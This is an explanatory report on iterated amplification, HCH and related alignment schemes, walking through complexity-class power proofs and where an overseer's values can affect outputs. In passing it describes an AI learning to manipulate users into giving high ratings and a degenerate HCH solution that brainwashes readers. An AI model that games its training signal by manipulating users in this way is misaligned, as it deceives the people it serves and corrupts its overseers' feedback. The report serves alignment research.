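# Human values in amplified AI systems whose overseer only follows an algorithm

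## Background: amplification, and what it means for a person to follow an algorithm

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks too large for one person to carry out or check. An overseer, usually a person, splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of an AI assistant and combines their answers. The assistant then learns to produce the combined answer directly, and the overseer uses the improved assistant to answer harder questions. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano developed the method in the mid-2010s, hoping it would produce systems that greatly exceed human ability and still act as people want.

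Machine learning needs a training signal, some way of telling better outputs from worse. In Go the rules supply one, and in image labelling people do. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei pointed to tasks where neither source works, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, because nobody can take in enough of the situation to judge what the system did. If developers instead train on something measurable, such as users' reported satisfaction, the system may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. Amplification builds a training signal for these tasks from answers to smaller questions, which people can judge.

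### The loop of amplification and distillation

Suppose a person, H, wants to know the largest risks in carrying out a hundred-page engineering design. H has an assistant, A₀, that can answer simple questions about a page or two. H asks one copy of A₀ which components are untested and another how much slack the schedule has, then writes an answer from their replies without reading the whole document. H and the copies together make up the amplified system, Amplifyᴴ(A₀), which is slower than A₀ but gives better answers.

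Distillation makes the improvement cheap. A new model, A₁, trains on many questions paired with the answers that Amplifyᴴ(A₀) gave, until it gives similar answers in one step. H now works with copies of A₁, which can handle questions that defeated A₀. The answers of Amplifyᴴ(A₁) are therefore better again, and they become the training data for A₂. In symbols:

Aₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplifyᴴ(Aₙ))

OpenAI, where Christiano and his co-authors worked, described the goal as a fully automated system that can solve highly composite tasks, even though training began with no direct signal for them.

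The 2018 implementation ran these stages at the same time. The assistant started out answering at random, so the amplified system was at first no better than H alone. The assistant first learned to answer the questions that H could answer unaided. H could then break slightly harder questions into those, and the assistant learned to answer the harder ones too. As this process repeated, the assistant was always being trained to match a system slightly more capable than itself. To save H's time, Christiano and colleagues trained a second model on transcripts of H's choices (which sub-question to ask next, what to answer at the end) and used it to generate the training data. The overseer in such a system can therefore be a model that imitates a person.

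Christiano and colleagues describe the objective as implicit in how the human coordinates the copies, and no reward function defines a good answer for the assistant. They write that combining the replies usually takes "both facts and value judgments". In the engineering example, H may rank a risk to the workers above a risk to the delivery date. The assistant learns that ranking only because H's answers reflect it.

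### HCH, the ideal behind the loop

Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses the name imitative amplification for the version of the loop in which a model M learns to imitate a person who has access to M. If the imitation ever became perfect, M would satisfy an equation:

M(Q) = H(Q, M) for every question Q

Here H(Q, M) is the answer the person gives to Q when they can ask M questions. Since M appears on both sides, the equation describes a person who consults a perfect imitation of a person who consults a perfect imitation, and so on. Christiano had already named this object HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), an essay he first posted in January 2016, describes a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers questions exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine.

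The recursion has to stop somewhere, because if Hugh forwards every question unchanged, the copies go on forever and none of them does any work. In the comments under Christiano's essay, a reader called Vaniver gave an example that does stop. Hugh faces a mathematical conjecture and sees that he could prove it if he had three lemmas, so he passes each lemma to a copy. The copy working on the first lemma splits it into smaller lemmas, the next copy down proves one of these, and the proofs then travel back up. When the questions do not shrink in this way, the recursive definition of HCH can have several solutions. Another reader worried about a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer, which would also satisfy the definition. Christiano agreed that HCH is not unique in such cases, and said that ruling out a bad solution would take work.

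Even a modest tree takes a lot of labour. One reader proposed a tree with ten levels, in which each person thinks for a day and asks ten questions of the level below. This would take about 1.1 billion working days, or three million years. Christiano guessed that such a tree might get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if the copies had an extra way to share large objects, but he admitted that most people were less optimistic.

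Christiano proposed HCH as a definition rather than a machine to build, and nobody can build it. The common idea that an AI should do what we would want "on reflection", or after enough thought and good advice, is too vague to serve as a target for training. HCH replaces it with an exact definition, given a particular person and amount of thinking time. Christiano called HCH the best way he then knew to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", though he acknowledged that it had plenty of problems.

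He also defined versions that a real system could implement. One of them uses a prediction algorithm P to predict what the person would say after consulting P itself. In the best case, which assumes a person who is "suitably prudent and wise", such a system would be as capable as P and would agree with the person's enlightened judgment. Christiano doubted that this version would be as capable as P, and he thought it was unclear whether it would keep reflecting the person's judgment at all. He saw a tension between these two aims, because if Hugh avoids risky questions and distrusts persuasive replies, he protects his own interests better but gets less done. Christiano left open whether a prudent person could achieve both.

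How much the system can do also depends on what the copies may send one another. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a non-profit that studied how people split up questions, gives each worker 15 minutes and uses the example of multiplying 351 by 5019. A worker can ask three copies for 300 × 5019, 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019, add their answers (1,505,700, 250,950 and 5,019), and report 1,761,669. These messages are all short text that somebody reads, and an HCH restricted to such messages is called weak HCH. Its workers cannot even begin to sort a list of a million items, because nobody can read one that long in 15 minutes.

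Strong HCH removes the bottleneck with pointers, short labels for stored objects of any size. A worker might receive the question "What is #1 × #2?" and can either open a pointer to see the number or pass it on unopened. One pointer can refer to a whole book, with a few sentences visible at a time and another pointer to the rest. Strong HCH also added follow-up messages to copies that a worker has already consulted. In his later writing, Christiano tends to call this stronger form simply HCH.

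### Intent alignment and capability

In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano defined intent alignment as the property that an AI "is trying to do what you want it to do". His earlier essay *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) illustrates "trying" with an assistant that believes a person, H, likes apples and goes out to buy some, when H prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned because it was trying to do what H wants, even though it was wrong about H's tastes. Better information about those tastes would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. He also counts an assistant as aligned if it fails to foresee a side effect or makes a moral error in good faith.

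A system's capability is the range of tasks it succeeds at. This is distinct from alignment, since a pocket calculator multiplies correctly whatever its owner intends to do with the result, and an assistant devoted to its user may be bad at multiplication. The distinction is less clear in borderline cases. Christiano noted that it may make no sense to ask whether a system is aligned if it is too weak to recognise or communicate with its user. He also called his definition of alignment extremely imprecise, because researchers haven't settled what "trying" means for an AI, and are even less settled on what it means for a person to want something. An assistant that buys apples by mistake is easy to classify, but one that fundamentally misunderstands what H wants is much harder, since its behaviour could look just like that of a system pursuing some other goal.

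The definition is still useful here because it shows what kind of evidence would bear on alignment. Correct answers are evidence of capability, but assessing intent alignment requires knowing what the system is trying to do when it answers, and whether it would also serve the user where no answer key exists. Corrigibility, the disposition to help users and keep them informed and in control, is hard to assess for the same reason.

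### Complexity classes

Researchers used complexity classes, a concept from theoretical computer science, to study how powerful schemes like HCH could be. A complexity class is a set of problems, usually with yes-or-no answers, that an algorithm can solve within some limit on resources, which normally depends on the input's length, n. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. In exponential time, the number of steps may grow like 2ⁿ, or like 2 raised to some fixed power of n. For an input of length 100, n² is ten thousand and 2ⁿ has 31 digits.

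Six classes matter for the proofs about amplification:

- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, such as whether a road map has a route of less than 100 kilometres between two towns.
- NP contains the problems in which a short piece of evidence lets an algorithm confirm any "yes" in polynomial time, such as whether a host can seat the wedding guests at ten tables without putting enemies together (the evidence is a seating plan).
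- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as whether the player to move can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size.
- EXP contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time, such as the same question about chess on ever larger boards, where pieces can shuttle back and forth and a game can last exponentially many moves.
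- NEXP contains the problems in which an algorithm can confirm any "yes" in exponential time from evidence that may itself be exponentially long, such as whether a given set of patterned tiles can cover a square hall with all edges matching, when the question states the hall's width only as a number in digits.
- R contains every problem that some algorithm is sure to settle eventually, with no limit on time or memory, such as whether a statement about adding and comparing whole numbers is true (for example, that 3-pence and 5-pence coins can make up every sum above 7 pence).

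Each class on the list includes all those before it. Some problems are outside even R, such as deciding whether any given program will ever stop.

Evan Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) measures amplification and several rival schemes on this scale. It assumes that a person working alone can reliably solve every problem in P and nothing harder, and asks which larger class the person can reach with the help of an ideally trained model. The assumption is false if taken literally. One reader commented that he could solve NP-complete logic puzzles with fewer than ten clauses but could not multiply a trillion numbers, a task in P. Complexity classes describe how the resources a problem requires grow as inputs get longer, while a person has a fixed number of hours. The assumption makes better sense as an idealisation in which "a person" means any procedure that runs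 in polynomial time.

### Turing's human computer

The idea of a person as a procedure is older than electronic computers. In the 1930s a "computer" was somebody who calculated for a living, and Alan Turing's 1936 paper *On Computable Numbers* analyses such a person working on squared paper. The person's next step depends only on the symbols in view and on a "state of mind", and Turing argued that a finite number of symbols and states is enough. He then replaced the person with what we now call a Turing machine. It has a long tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table. For each state and symbol read, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the state to enter next.

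One passage of the 1936 paper closely resembles HCH. Turing imagines that the person does a single step, writes a note explaining how to go on, and leaves. Later the person returns, with no memory of the work, and continues from the note. If the note contains everything needed to continue, a different person could do each step, and together they would finish the calculation just as well.

Fourteen years later, Turing (1950) used the human computer again in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* to explain digital computers to a general audience. The human computer follows fixed rules and "has no authority to deviate from them in any detail". The rules come in a book, which changes with each new job, and the human computer has unlimited paper. In the machine, the store replaces the paper and the rule book, the executive unit carries out the individual operations, and the control makes sure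 the machine follows the instructions correctly and in the right order. Turing admitted that the rule book was a convenient fiction, since real human computers remember what they have to do. To have a machine do a human computer's job, he wrote, one asks the person how it is done and turns the answer into a table of instructions.

A person following fixed rules can still act differently as circumstances change. Turing gives the example of a mother who wants her son Tommy to stop at the cobbler's each morning to see whether her shoes are ready. She can pin up a notice in the hall that tells him to call there, and to destroy the notice once he has brought the shoes home. What Tommy does each morning then depends on the state of the shoes, not on his opinion of the shoes, the cobbler or his mother, and any other child who obeyed the notice would do the same. A person who follows an algorithm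 can likewise respond to circumstances in very complicated ways without contributing anything personal to the result, so a kind clerk and a cruel one who follow the same rules will produce the same sums.

The best-known proofs of HCH's power replace Hugh with a clerk of this sort. Ought observed that a system with pointers can carry out any computation, for instance by having each worker perform one step of a universal Turing machine, which can run any other Turing machine's program. Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* uses the same idea to prove that strong HCH can solve every problem in R, with a human who only looks up the next step and passes the tape along.

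In the first amplification experiments, a hand-coded algorithm took the place of the human overseer. Christiano and colleagues tested their training loop on five artificial tasks, one of which was to apply a given shuffling of 64 numbers up to 64 times in a row and report where a particular number ends up. The algorithm split such questions by a fixed rule. For example, it split applying the shuffle sixteen times into applying it eight times and then eight times more. The assistant learned all five tasks from tens of thousands of these decompositions, whereas ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of worked examples, though training was modestly slower. This was good evidence that the loop can be stable and efficient without an external reward. Christiano and colleagues said explicitly that the experiments did not show whether people can break down interesting real-world tasks.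 The tasks also required no value judgments, since each had one correct answer that a program could compute.

Christiano proposed HCH because of what a person's judgment might become with enough help, but the theorems about its power concern an overseer who exercises no judgment. Both put a person in the position marked H in the equation for M, so it is easy to slide from "HCH can solve every problem in R" to "a system that extends my judgment can solve every problem in R". Anyone drawing a conclusion about alignment from such a theorem has to ask whether it still holds when Hugh uses his own judgment instead of following an algorithm, and what it could then show about whether the answers still serve what he wants.

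## Reading a power proof: what the person does in it

Every power proof about amplification includes instructions for the person. The rest of the proof shows that if the person follows them, an ideal model trained with that person answers correctly. The quickest way to understand such a proof is to find the instructions and carry them out by hand on a small case. For the proofs about HCH, this takes a few minutes, because each copy of the person looks up a line or two in a table and passes on a note.

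### The definition of access

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger treats a training scheme as a way to produce a model M by minimising a loss, a number that measures how far M falls short of the training target. The target depends on what the person, H, does during training. Hubinger therefore fixes H's behaviour with a strategy, which gives H's response to every possible input. A scheme accesses a complexity class C if, for every problem in C, some strategy for H makes every optimal model answer every instance of the problem correctly. In symbols:

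∀ problem L ∈ C, ∃ strategy for H, ∀ M optimal under that strategy, ∀ input x: M(x) = "yes" exactly when x ∈ L

Here L is the set of inputs whose correct answer is "yes".

The order of the phrases matters. Because "every problem" comes first, each problem can have its own strategy, so a person testing whether numbers are prime may follow different instructions from a person analysing chess positions. But H has to settle on the strategy before anyone picks the input, so the same instructions must work for 7 and for a number with a thousand digits. "Every optimal model" comes after the strategy, so the strategy fails if any of the models tied for the lowest loss answers wrongly. Whoever writes the proof picks the strategy, which limits what the proof can show about H's own values.

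Besides limiting H to polynomial time, Hubinger assumes that the model, M, and its training have unlimited computing power. He also gives H oracle access to M during training, so each question H asks M counts as a single step, however long the answer would take to compute. The time limit therefore applies only to the work H does personally. One reader who went back over the proofs and talked to Hubinger concluded that H could not run in polynomial time without this access.

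H can have access to a correct answer without being able to verify it. Suppose an optimal model answers that White can force a win from some position on an enormous chessboard. H cannot check this in polynomial time, and trusts the answer only by assuming the model is optimal, which a real model may not be.

### Weak HCH reaches PSPACE: one step per copy

In imitative amplification, the loss is

loss = −E[log M(H(q, M) | q)]

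where M(a | q) is the probability that M gives to answer a when the question is q, and E is the average over a distribution that includes every possible question. The loss is zero, its minimum, only if M puts all its probability on H's answer to every question. An optimal model therefore satisfies the HCH equation, M(q) = H(q, M), even on strange questions that no user would ask. The proofs rely on this, because H's strategies generate a great many strange questions.

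Now take any problem in PSPACE. Some Turing machine T solves it with a number of tape squares that is polynomial in the length of the input. H follows two rules:

1. Given an input to the original problem, write it on T's tape, put T in its starting state and ask M what verdict T will reach from there. Return M's reply.
2. Given a position of T (its state, the contents of its tape and the location of its head), carry out one step. If T accepts or rejects, return that verdict. Otherwise ask M what verdict T will reach from the new position, and return M's reply.

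A small example is checking the parity of 101, meaning whether it contains an even number of 1s. This is far easier than the hardest problems in PSPACE, but the copies would do the same kind of work on those. The machine has two states, E for an even number of 1s so far and O for an odd number. It starts in E on the leftmost digit and moves right one square at a time. A 1 switches the state, and a 0 leaves it unchanged. When the machine reaches a blank square, it accepts if it is in E and rejects if it is in O.

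In the messages below, parentheses mark the square under the head, so "O: 1(0)1" describes a machine in state O with 101 on its tape and its head on the middle digit.

| Copy | Message it receives | What it looks up | Message it sends to the next copy | Reply it gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does 101 contain an even number of 1s? | Start in E on the leftmost digit | E: (1)01 | accept |
| 2 | E: (1)01 | In E on 1: switch to O, move right | O: 1(0)1 | accept |
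| 3 | O: 1(0)1 | In O on 0: stay in O, move right | O: 10(1) | accept |
| 4 | O: 10(1) | In O on 1: switch to E, move right | E: 101( ) | accept |
| 5 | E: 101( ) | In E on a blank: accept | none | accept |

Four messages go down the chain. Copy 5 then replies "accept" to copy 4, which repeats it to copy 3, and so on until copy 1 gives the answer to whoever asked. Hubinger's version starts T on an empty tape and copies the original question into every message. Putting the digits on the tape from the start, as textbooks do, keeps the messages shorter.

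Hubinger proves that every optimal model gets such questions right, by induction on the number of steps T has left. With one step left, as for copy 5, H reads the verdict from T's table without asking M. M matches H on every question, so M gives the same verdict. With two steps left, H repeats M's reply to a question with one step left, which is correct. The same reasoning applies to three steps, four steps, and so on back to the starting position.

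The induction works because each question is closer to a stopping point than the one before it. Otherwise, HCH can have several solutions, and M can be wrong without being penalized. In the comments under Hubinger's *AI safety via market making*, a reader imagined a person who answers "What is 100 + 100?" by asking a copy for 2 × 100, which the copy answers by asking another copy for 100 + 100, and so on. The last copy runs out of budget and says 150, and the copies before it repeat that answer. A model that answers 150 to both questions matches this person perfectly, and so does a model that answers 200. Hubinger observed in the same discussion that whatever selects among such solutions could have a lot of power over the result.

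The limit on memory matters at only one point in the proof. Each copy has to read the whole tape and write it out again, so the tape must be short enough for H to copy in polynomial time. The number of steps has no such limit, because the definition of access does not restrict how many copies the chain can contain. A machine with a hundred squares for binary digits can pass through more than 2¹⁰⁰ positions before it stops, and the chain would then contain more than 2¹⁰⁰ copies.

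### Weak HCH reaches EXP: one square per question

The one-step strategy fails when T needs an exponentially long tape, because no copy could read messages that long. A different strategy avoids sending the tape by using only questions of the form "What is in square j at step i?"

If a machine runs for 2²⁰ (1,048,576) steps on a 20-digit input, its head can reach a new square at every step, so it may use about a million squares. At 3,000 characters a page, a message with the whole tape could fill 350 pages, and the copies would have to write it out again for every step. But if the steps and the squares are each numbered from 0 to 1,048,575, each number takes only 20 binary digits. A question about one square at one step contains two such numbers, or at most 14 decimal digits.

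The answer to a question gives the symbol in the square and, if the head is there, the state of the machine. To work out square j at step i, a copy asks M about square j and its immediate neighbours at step i − 1. These are enough, because the head moves at most one square at a time:

- If the head was on none of these squares, the symbol in square j is the same as before.
- If the head was on square j, the copy looks up what T writes there and whether the head moves away.
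- If the head was on a neighbour, the copy looks up whether the head moves onto square j, and in which state.

At step 0 the copy asks nothing, since it can read the starting tape off the input.

In the parity machine example, with the squares of 101 numbered from 0, one copy is asked what is in square 2 at step 2. It receives three replies about step 1: square 1 holds a 0 with the head on it in state O, square 2 holds a 1, and square 3 is blank. According to the table, a machine in state O that reads a 0 stays in O and moves right, so the copy answers that square 2 holds a 1 with the head on it in state O.

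The copy with the original question needs only T's final result. If T always finishes at square 0, this copy asks what is in that square at the last step and looks up whether T accepts. Hubinger numbers the squares outward from the head, so the result is always at square 0, wherever on the tape T finishes.

The same method works for every problem in EXP. If a machine runs for 2 to the power nᶜ steps, for some fixed c, its step numbers have about nᶜ binary digits, which H can read and write in polynomial time. If T ran for 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps, a step number alone would have 2ⁿ digits, and the strategy would fail for the same reason the one-step strategy fails on long tapes.

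The strategy needs a great deal of work from somebody other than H. The machine with 2²⁰ steps has about 1.1 trillion pairs of a square and a step. In a tree of people who never reused one another's answers, the number of people would have about half a million digits, because each person asks three more and the questions go back through a million steps. In the proof, the optimal model has every answer ready, so each copy of H asks three questions and consults a table.

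Hubinger first used this method for market making, a different scheme, and listed weak HCH under PSPACE. A reader sketched the version for amplification in a comment on the post. Hubinger replied that he had been working on a similar proof and had understated amplification's power. He later moved weak HCH to EXP in his list.

### Strong HCH reaches R: pointers in place of the tape

Pointers let the copies use the one-step strategy again, on a tape of any length. Hubinger stores the tape as two chains, one running left from the head and the other running right. Each link holds one symbol and a pointer to the next link.

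At the start of the parity calculation, the message to copy 2 would be "state E, left: nothing, head: 1, right: #1". Here #1 points to the text "0, then #2", and #2 points to "1, then nothing". Copy 2 looks up the rule for reading a 1 in state E, which says to switch to state O and move right. It stores the digit it is leaving behind as #3, "1, then nothing", and opens #1 to find the digit now under the head. Its message to copy 3 is "state O, left: #3, head: 0, right: #2". Copy 2 never opens #2, so it doesn't learn how many more digits there are.

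Ought's sketch of a universal Turing machine run by people stores the tape in much the same way, as a list that workers can follow in either direction. The gain over weak HCH comes from not copying the tape. A step takes the same short time however much tape T has used, and in Hubinger's version only the time spent copying out the original question grows. The proof therefore covers every machine that is certain to halt, and these are the machines that solve the problems in R. The halting condition is essential because the induction is on the number of steps T has left. If T ran forever, the chain of questions would never end, and M could give any answer, just as it could reply 150 to "What is 100 + 100?"

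The copies can now handle objects that no person could read in a lifetime, but they rarely look at these objects. The proof assumes that each pointer always leads to exactly the text that somebody stored there.

### Debate reaches PSPACE: the judge checks one line

This way of measuring alignment schemes began with debate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI agents, here called Alice and Bob, to argue in front of a human judge in a zero-sum game. Both agents see a question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements. The judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.

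For the theory, they replaced the judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H that reads the statements and outputs a single bit. If H answers questions alone, the result is P. If an agent proposes a solution x and H checks it, the system answers "yes" when some x passes the check, or ∃x H(q, x), which gives NP. If Bob may reply with an objection y, Alice wins only if some x of hers survives every y:

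∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

Each further round adds another quantifier. When the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class is PSPACE.

The proof takes two sentences, because a textbook theorem does the hard part. For any problem in PSPACE and any input q, one can write a formula

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

that is true exactly when the answer to q is "yes". Alice fills in the variables marked ∃ ("there exists") and tries to make the last part true. Bob fills in those marked ∀ ("for all") and tries to make it false. With perfect play Alice wins if and only if the formula is true.

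A formula with three variables shows how little the judge does:

∃a ∀b ∃c: (a = 1 or b = 1) and b ≠ c

Each variable is 0 or 1. Alice sets a = 1, Bob sets b = 0, and Alice sets c = 1. The judge puts these values into the expression after the colon, finds that it is true and declares Alice the winner. The judge has checked one of the eight possible combinations. Alice can always win by setting c to the opposite of b. If she had to choose c before seeing b, Bob could win by copying her choice, so the formula with the quantifiers in that order would be false. With a hundred variables, the judge would still check only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations.

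Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about how many primes lie below a given number. Suppose the limit is 16 and Alice claims there are seven primes, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to divide her total between the lower and upper halves of the range. If she says four below 8 and three from 8 to 15, Bob challenges the three. She divides it into one from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and he challenges the two. She then says one of these is 12 or 13 and the other is 14 or 15. Bob challenges the second claim, and she has to pick a number, so she says 15. The judge has to check four small additions and whether 15 is prime. It isn't, so Alice loses. Her best play is to say six at the start. For numbers of n binary digits, the debate needs only about n rounds, although the range contains 2ⁿ numbers.

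The judge in this proof does as little as a copy of H in HCH, but the agents' arguments are more like the way people resolve disputes. In the comments under Hubinger's post, one reader found the Turing-machine proofs less convincing for this reason. The reader did not expect any of the schemes to actually simulate Turing machines, but thought that narrowing a disagreement to one checkable point was close to the reason debate might reward honesty in practice. Irving and colleagues called their own complexity arguments "analogies only". They did not expect practical training to reach all of PSPACE, and took the result as a sign that supervision need not be the limiting factor.

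Later work has reduced the judge's reading further. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts how many bits of a debate the judge has to inspect. For any problem that debate can solve, there is a debate in which this number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Other recent theory, including *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), separates the judge's algorithm from human judgment, which it represents as a black box that the algorithm consults sparingly.

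Irving and colleagues expected debate and amplification to have similar power in theory, and matched both to PSPACE. Debate corresponds to games of polynomial length, and amplification to recursion of polynomial depth, where depth is the length of the chain of questions from the top copy to the bottom one. Hubinger sets no limit on depth. In the EXP proof, a question about step 1,048,575 depends on a chain of questions that goes back to step 0. The two results for amplification don't conflict, because the gap between PSPACE and EXP comes from this extra depth.

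### Market making: the person ignores most arguments

In market making, Hubinger trains one model, M, to predict what H will conclude about a question after hearing the relevant arguments. A second model, Adv, looks for an argument that will move H as far as possible from M's prediction. Training continues until the predictions stop changing. The developers then discard Adv and use M to answer questions.

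A reader objected that this reaches only NP, because H has to follow the whole argument without help. To add up a thousand numbers when H can add only two at a time, the argument would have to go through all thousand, whereas a debate could halve the list again and again. Hubinger's reply was to let arguments cite M's own predictions. Suppose that the numbers are 3, 8, 5 and 1. H accepts an argument only if it has one of two forms:

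- The sum of a list with one number is that number.
- The sum of this list is z, because M predicts x for the first half and y for the second half, and x + y = z.

If M were wrong about a list with a single number, Adv could use the first form to change H's mind, so a model that Adv cannot exploit is right about single numbers. It must then be right about pairs too, since Adv could otherwise change H's mind by citing the correct predictions for their halves. It therefore predicts 11 for the first pair and 6 for the second, and by the same reasoning 17 for the whole list. H never adds more than two numbers and ignores anything else Adv says.

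The proof that market making with pointers accesses R replaces the addition with a step of a Turing machine T. H listens only if Adv correctly states the next position of T and cites M's prediction of the verdict from there, or if T halts at once and Adv correctly reports the result. Hubinger constructed these rules so that Adv can exploit all but one set of predictions for the relevant questions. Once M makes those predictions, Adv gets no reward, but its presence during training rules out the wrong ones. Without pointers, H accepts arguments about the contents of one square at one step, and the scheme accesses EXP.

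### Recursive reward modeling: the evaluator becomes a clerk

Reward modeling trains a model of the user's feedback, then trains an agent to earn high scores from that model. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) extends this to work that users cannot evaluate alone. For example, if an agent writes a fantasy novel, a simpler agent can summarise the plot and check the spelling so that the user can judge the book. Still simpler agents may help train the helper, which makes the method recursive.

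The paper compares plain reward modeling to NP: an agent finds a solution, such as a round trip that visits every point of a network once, and the user checks it. It compares recursion of depth k to formulas with k alternating quantifiers, the same hierarchy that Irving and colleagues used to analyze debate. In this comparison, the user still evaluates what an agent has produced.

Hubinger proved a stronger result by changing what the user does. In his proof, H receives the agent's answer a to a question s, works out H(s, M) with the model's help, and scores the agent by how close the two answers are:

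score = −d(a, H(s, M))

where d is a measure of distance. (Hubinger writes d itself as the reward, but the closest match has to score highest.) The best possible agent gives exactly H's answer. Training therefore has the same optimum as imitative amplification, and H can use the same strategies as in weak HCH, provided that the answers are short enough to compare in polynomial time. This first gave PSPACE and, after the revision for weak HCH, EXP. Hubinger used the same argument for approval-based amplification, which trains M to produce answers that H, with M's help, approves of. So a user who was supposed to judge novels spends the proof calculating the contents of tape squares and marking down any agent that disagrees.

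### The results side by side

Nearly all the results in the table are lower bounds, so each scheme can solve at least the problems in its listed class, and a better strategy might solve more. Debate with polynomially many rounds is an exception, because it solves exactly the problems in PSPACE. Hubinger lists debate with cross-examination, which lets a debater question an earlier version of its opponent, at NEXP. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, reported this addition to debate, which came from OpenAI research in late 2019.

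| Scheme | Class | What the person does in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation learning | P | Solves the whole problem alone with a polynomial-time algorithm |
| Debate | PSPACE | Puts the debaters' choices into a formula and checks whether it comes out true |
| Weak HCH | EXP | Works out one tape square from the neighbouring squares one step earlier |
| Approval-based amplification | EXP | Works out one tape square with M's help and approves of answers that match |
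| Recursive reward modeling | EXP | Works out one tape square with M's help and rewards the agent for matching it |
| Market making without pointers | EXP | Accepts only arguments that work out one tape square correctly from M's predictions |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | Applies a fixed polynomial-time rule to a debate that includes answers from earlier versions of the debaters |
| Strong HCH | R | Carries out one step of a Turing machine and passes on pointers to the tape |
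| Market making with pointers | R | Accepts only arguments that give one step correctly and cite M's prediction for the rest |

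## Finding where a person's values can change the output

Someone following the rules for any job in the table above would give the user the same answer whether they despised the user or were a friend. But other people make choices before the work starts and after it ends, and their values can still change the output.

An analyst can trace these influences by starting with the question and working forward to the effects of the answer. At each step, the analyst identifies who decides what happens next and checks whether someone with different values could decide differently without breaking a rule. If so, the analyst follows the difference forward, since a later step may cancel it. Data need the same checks as instructions, because somebody measured or estimated every figure.

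### Five places where values can enter

An amplified system has five main entry points for human values:

1. Somebody picks the question. The same copies could work out which drug would save the most lives or which would earn the most money.
2. Somebody writes the strategy, which settles how the copies turn a question into an answer.
3. The strategy may leave judgment questions to the person, such as whether a risk is worth taking. The person answers these from their own judgment and not by rule.
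4. The person may have permission to refuse a task or depart from the rule.
5. Somebody acts on the answer. A list of a city's weakest bridges is useful to a repair crew and to a saboteur.

In the power proofs, the person following the strategy has no influence at any of these points. The proofs contain no judgment questions, and the strategy specifies H's response to every possible input, so even a refusal would have to be part of the strategy. The strategy's writer has limited freedom too. Once the problem L is fixed, any two strategies that satisfy the definition of access lead optimal models to the same correct answers, so the writer's values matter mostly in the choice of L.

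A user's question can also contain part of the strategy. A strategy for running a universal Turing machine works for every program, so a user who asks "What does this program output on this input?" supplies the rest of the instructions in the program. Anyone checking such a system for hidden values would have to read the questions, because they would find no hidden values in the strategy.

A person allowed to depart from the rule would have a great deal of power. In the chain of five copies that checked whether 101 contains an even number of 1s, copy 3 could reply "reject" when the rule requires "accept". Copies 2 and 1 would repeat the reply, and the user would get the wrong answer. A person allowed only to refuse has less power, because they can block an answer but not replace it. They can still influence which answers the user sees by refusing selectively.

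To use either permission well, the person has to know what the work is for, and people who carry out programs often don't. In 1948 Turing wrote about a "paper machine" for playing chess, a program in ordinary language for a person to follow. *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that the operator need not know how to play chess, or even that the symbols are chess moves. It also describes "The Game", a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich in which 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to their neighbours for four hours. They learn only the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian, so a student who would have objected to the sentence couldn't have known to do so during the exercise.

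A copy of H who receives the message "O: 1(0)1" knows about as little. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, every message also includes the original question, so a person allowed to refuse could at least do so based on the question. They still couldn't tell whether their own step would help or harm anybody.

### Why a rule-follower's values drop out

The claim that the person's values make no difference has a short proof. Write Hᵥ for a person with values v. This person follows strategy s if

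Hᵥ(q, M) = s(q, M) for every question q and every model M

Under imitative amplification, an optimal model trained with this person satisfies M(q) = Hᵥ(q, M) for every q. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

M(q) = s(q, M) for every question q

The values v no longer appear. A person with different values who follows s leads to the same equation, so the same models are optimal for both. If q is an instance of the problem that the theorem covers, all the optimal models agree on it, and their answer depends on q and s alone. In the language of probability,

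P(answer = a | q, s, v) = P(answer = a | q, s)

Anyone who already knows the question and the strategy therefore learns nothing from the answer about the values of the person who followed the strategy. On questions outside the problem, the equation may have several solutions, as with the person who keeps asking for 100 + 100. The training procedure may then affect which solution the model learns, but v still has no effect on it.

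The same argument applies to debate, market making and recursive reward modeling. In these schemes the person affects training only through verdicts, conclusions or scores, so if a strategy determines all of these, it doesn't matter which person follows it.

The equation takes the strategy s as given, and this condition is essential. If the person wrote the strategy, it may reflect their values, and so may the answer. For example, somebody who disapproves of smoking could write a medical score that deducts ten points from smokers. Everyone who applies the score will rank smokers lower, including people who smoke or think this is unfair.

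A rule can be complete enough to leave nothing to the person following it. A Turing machine's table, for example, lists one thing to do at each step, so someone who follows it has no choice through which to favor a particular result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* notes that a human being can work through the instructions without "any insight, intuition, or ingenuity". Many office procedures are less complete, because they include phrases like "where appropriate" that leave decisions to the person.

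A thought experiment can replace the algebra. We consider whether any answer could change if the person were swapped for someone equally careful with the opposite values, while the question, data and instructions stayed the same. This swap test and the hospital example below are original to this report.

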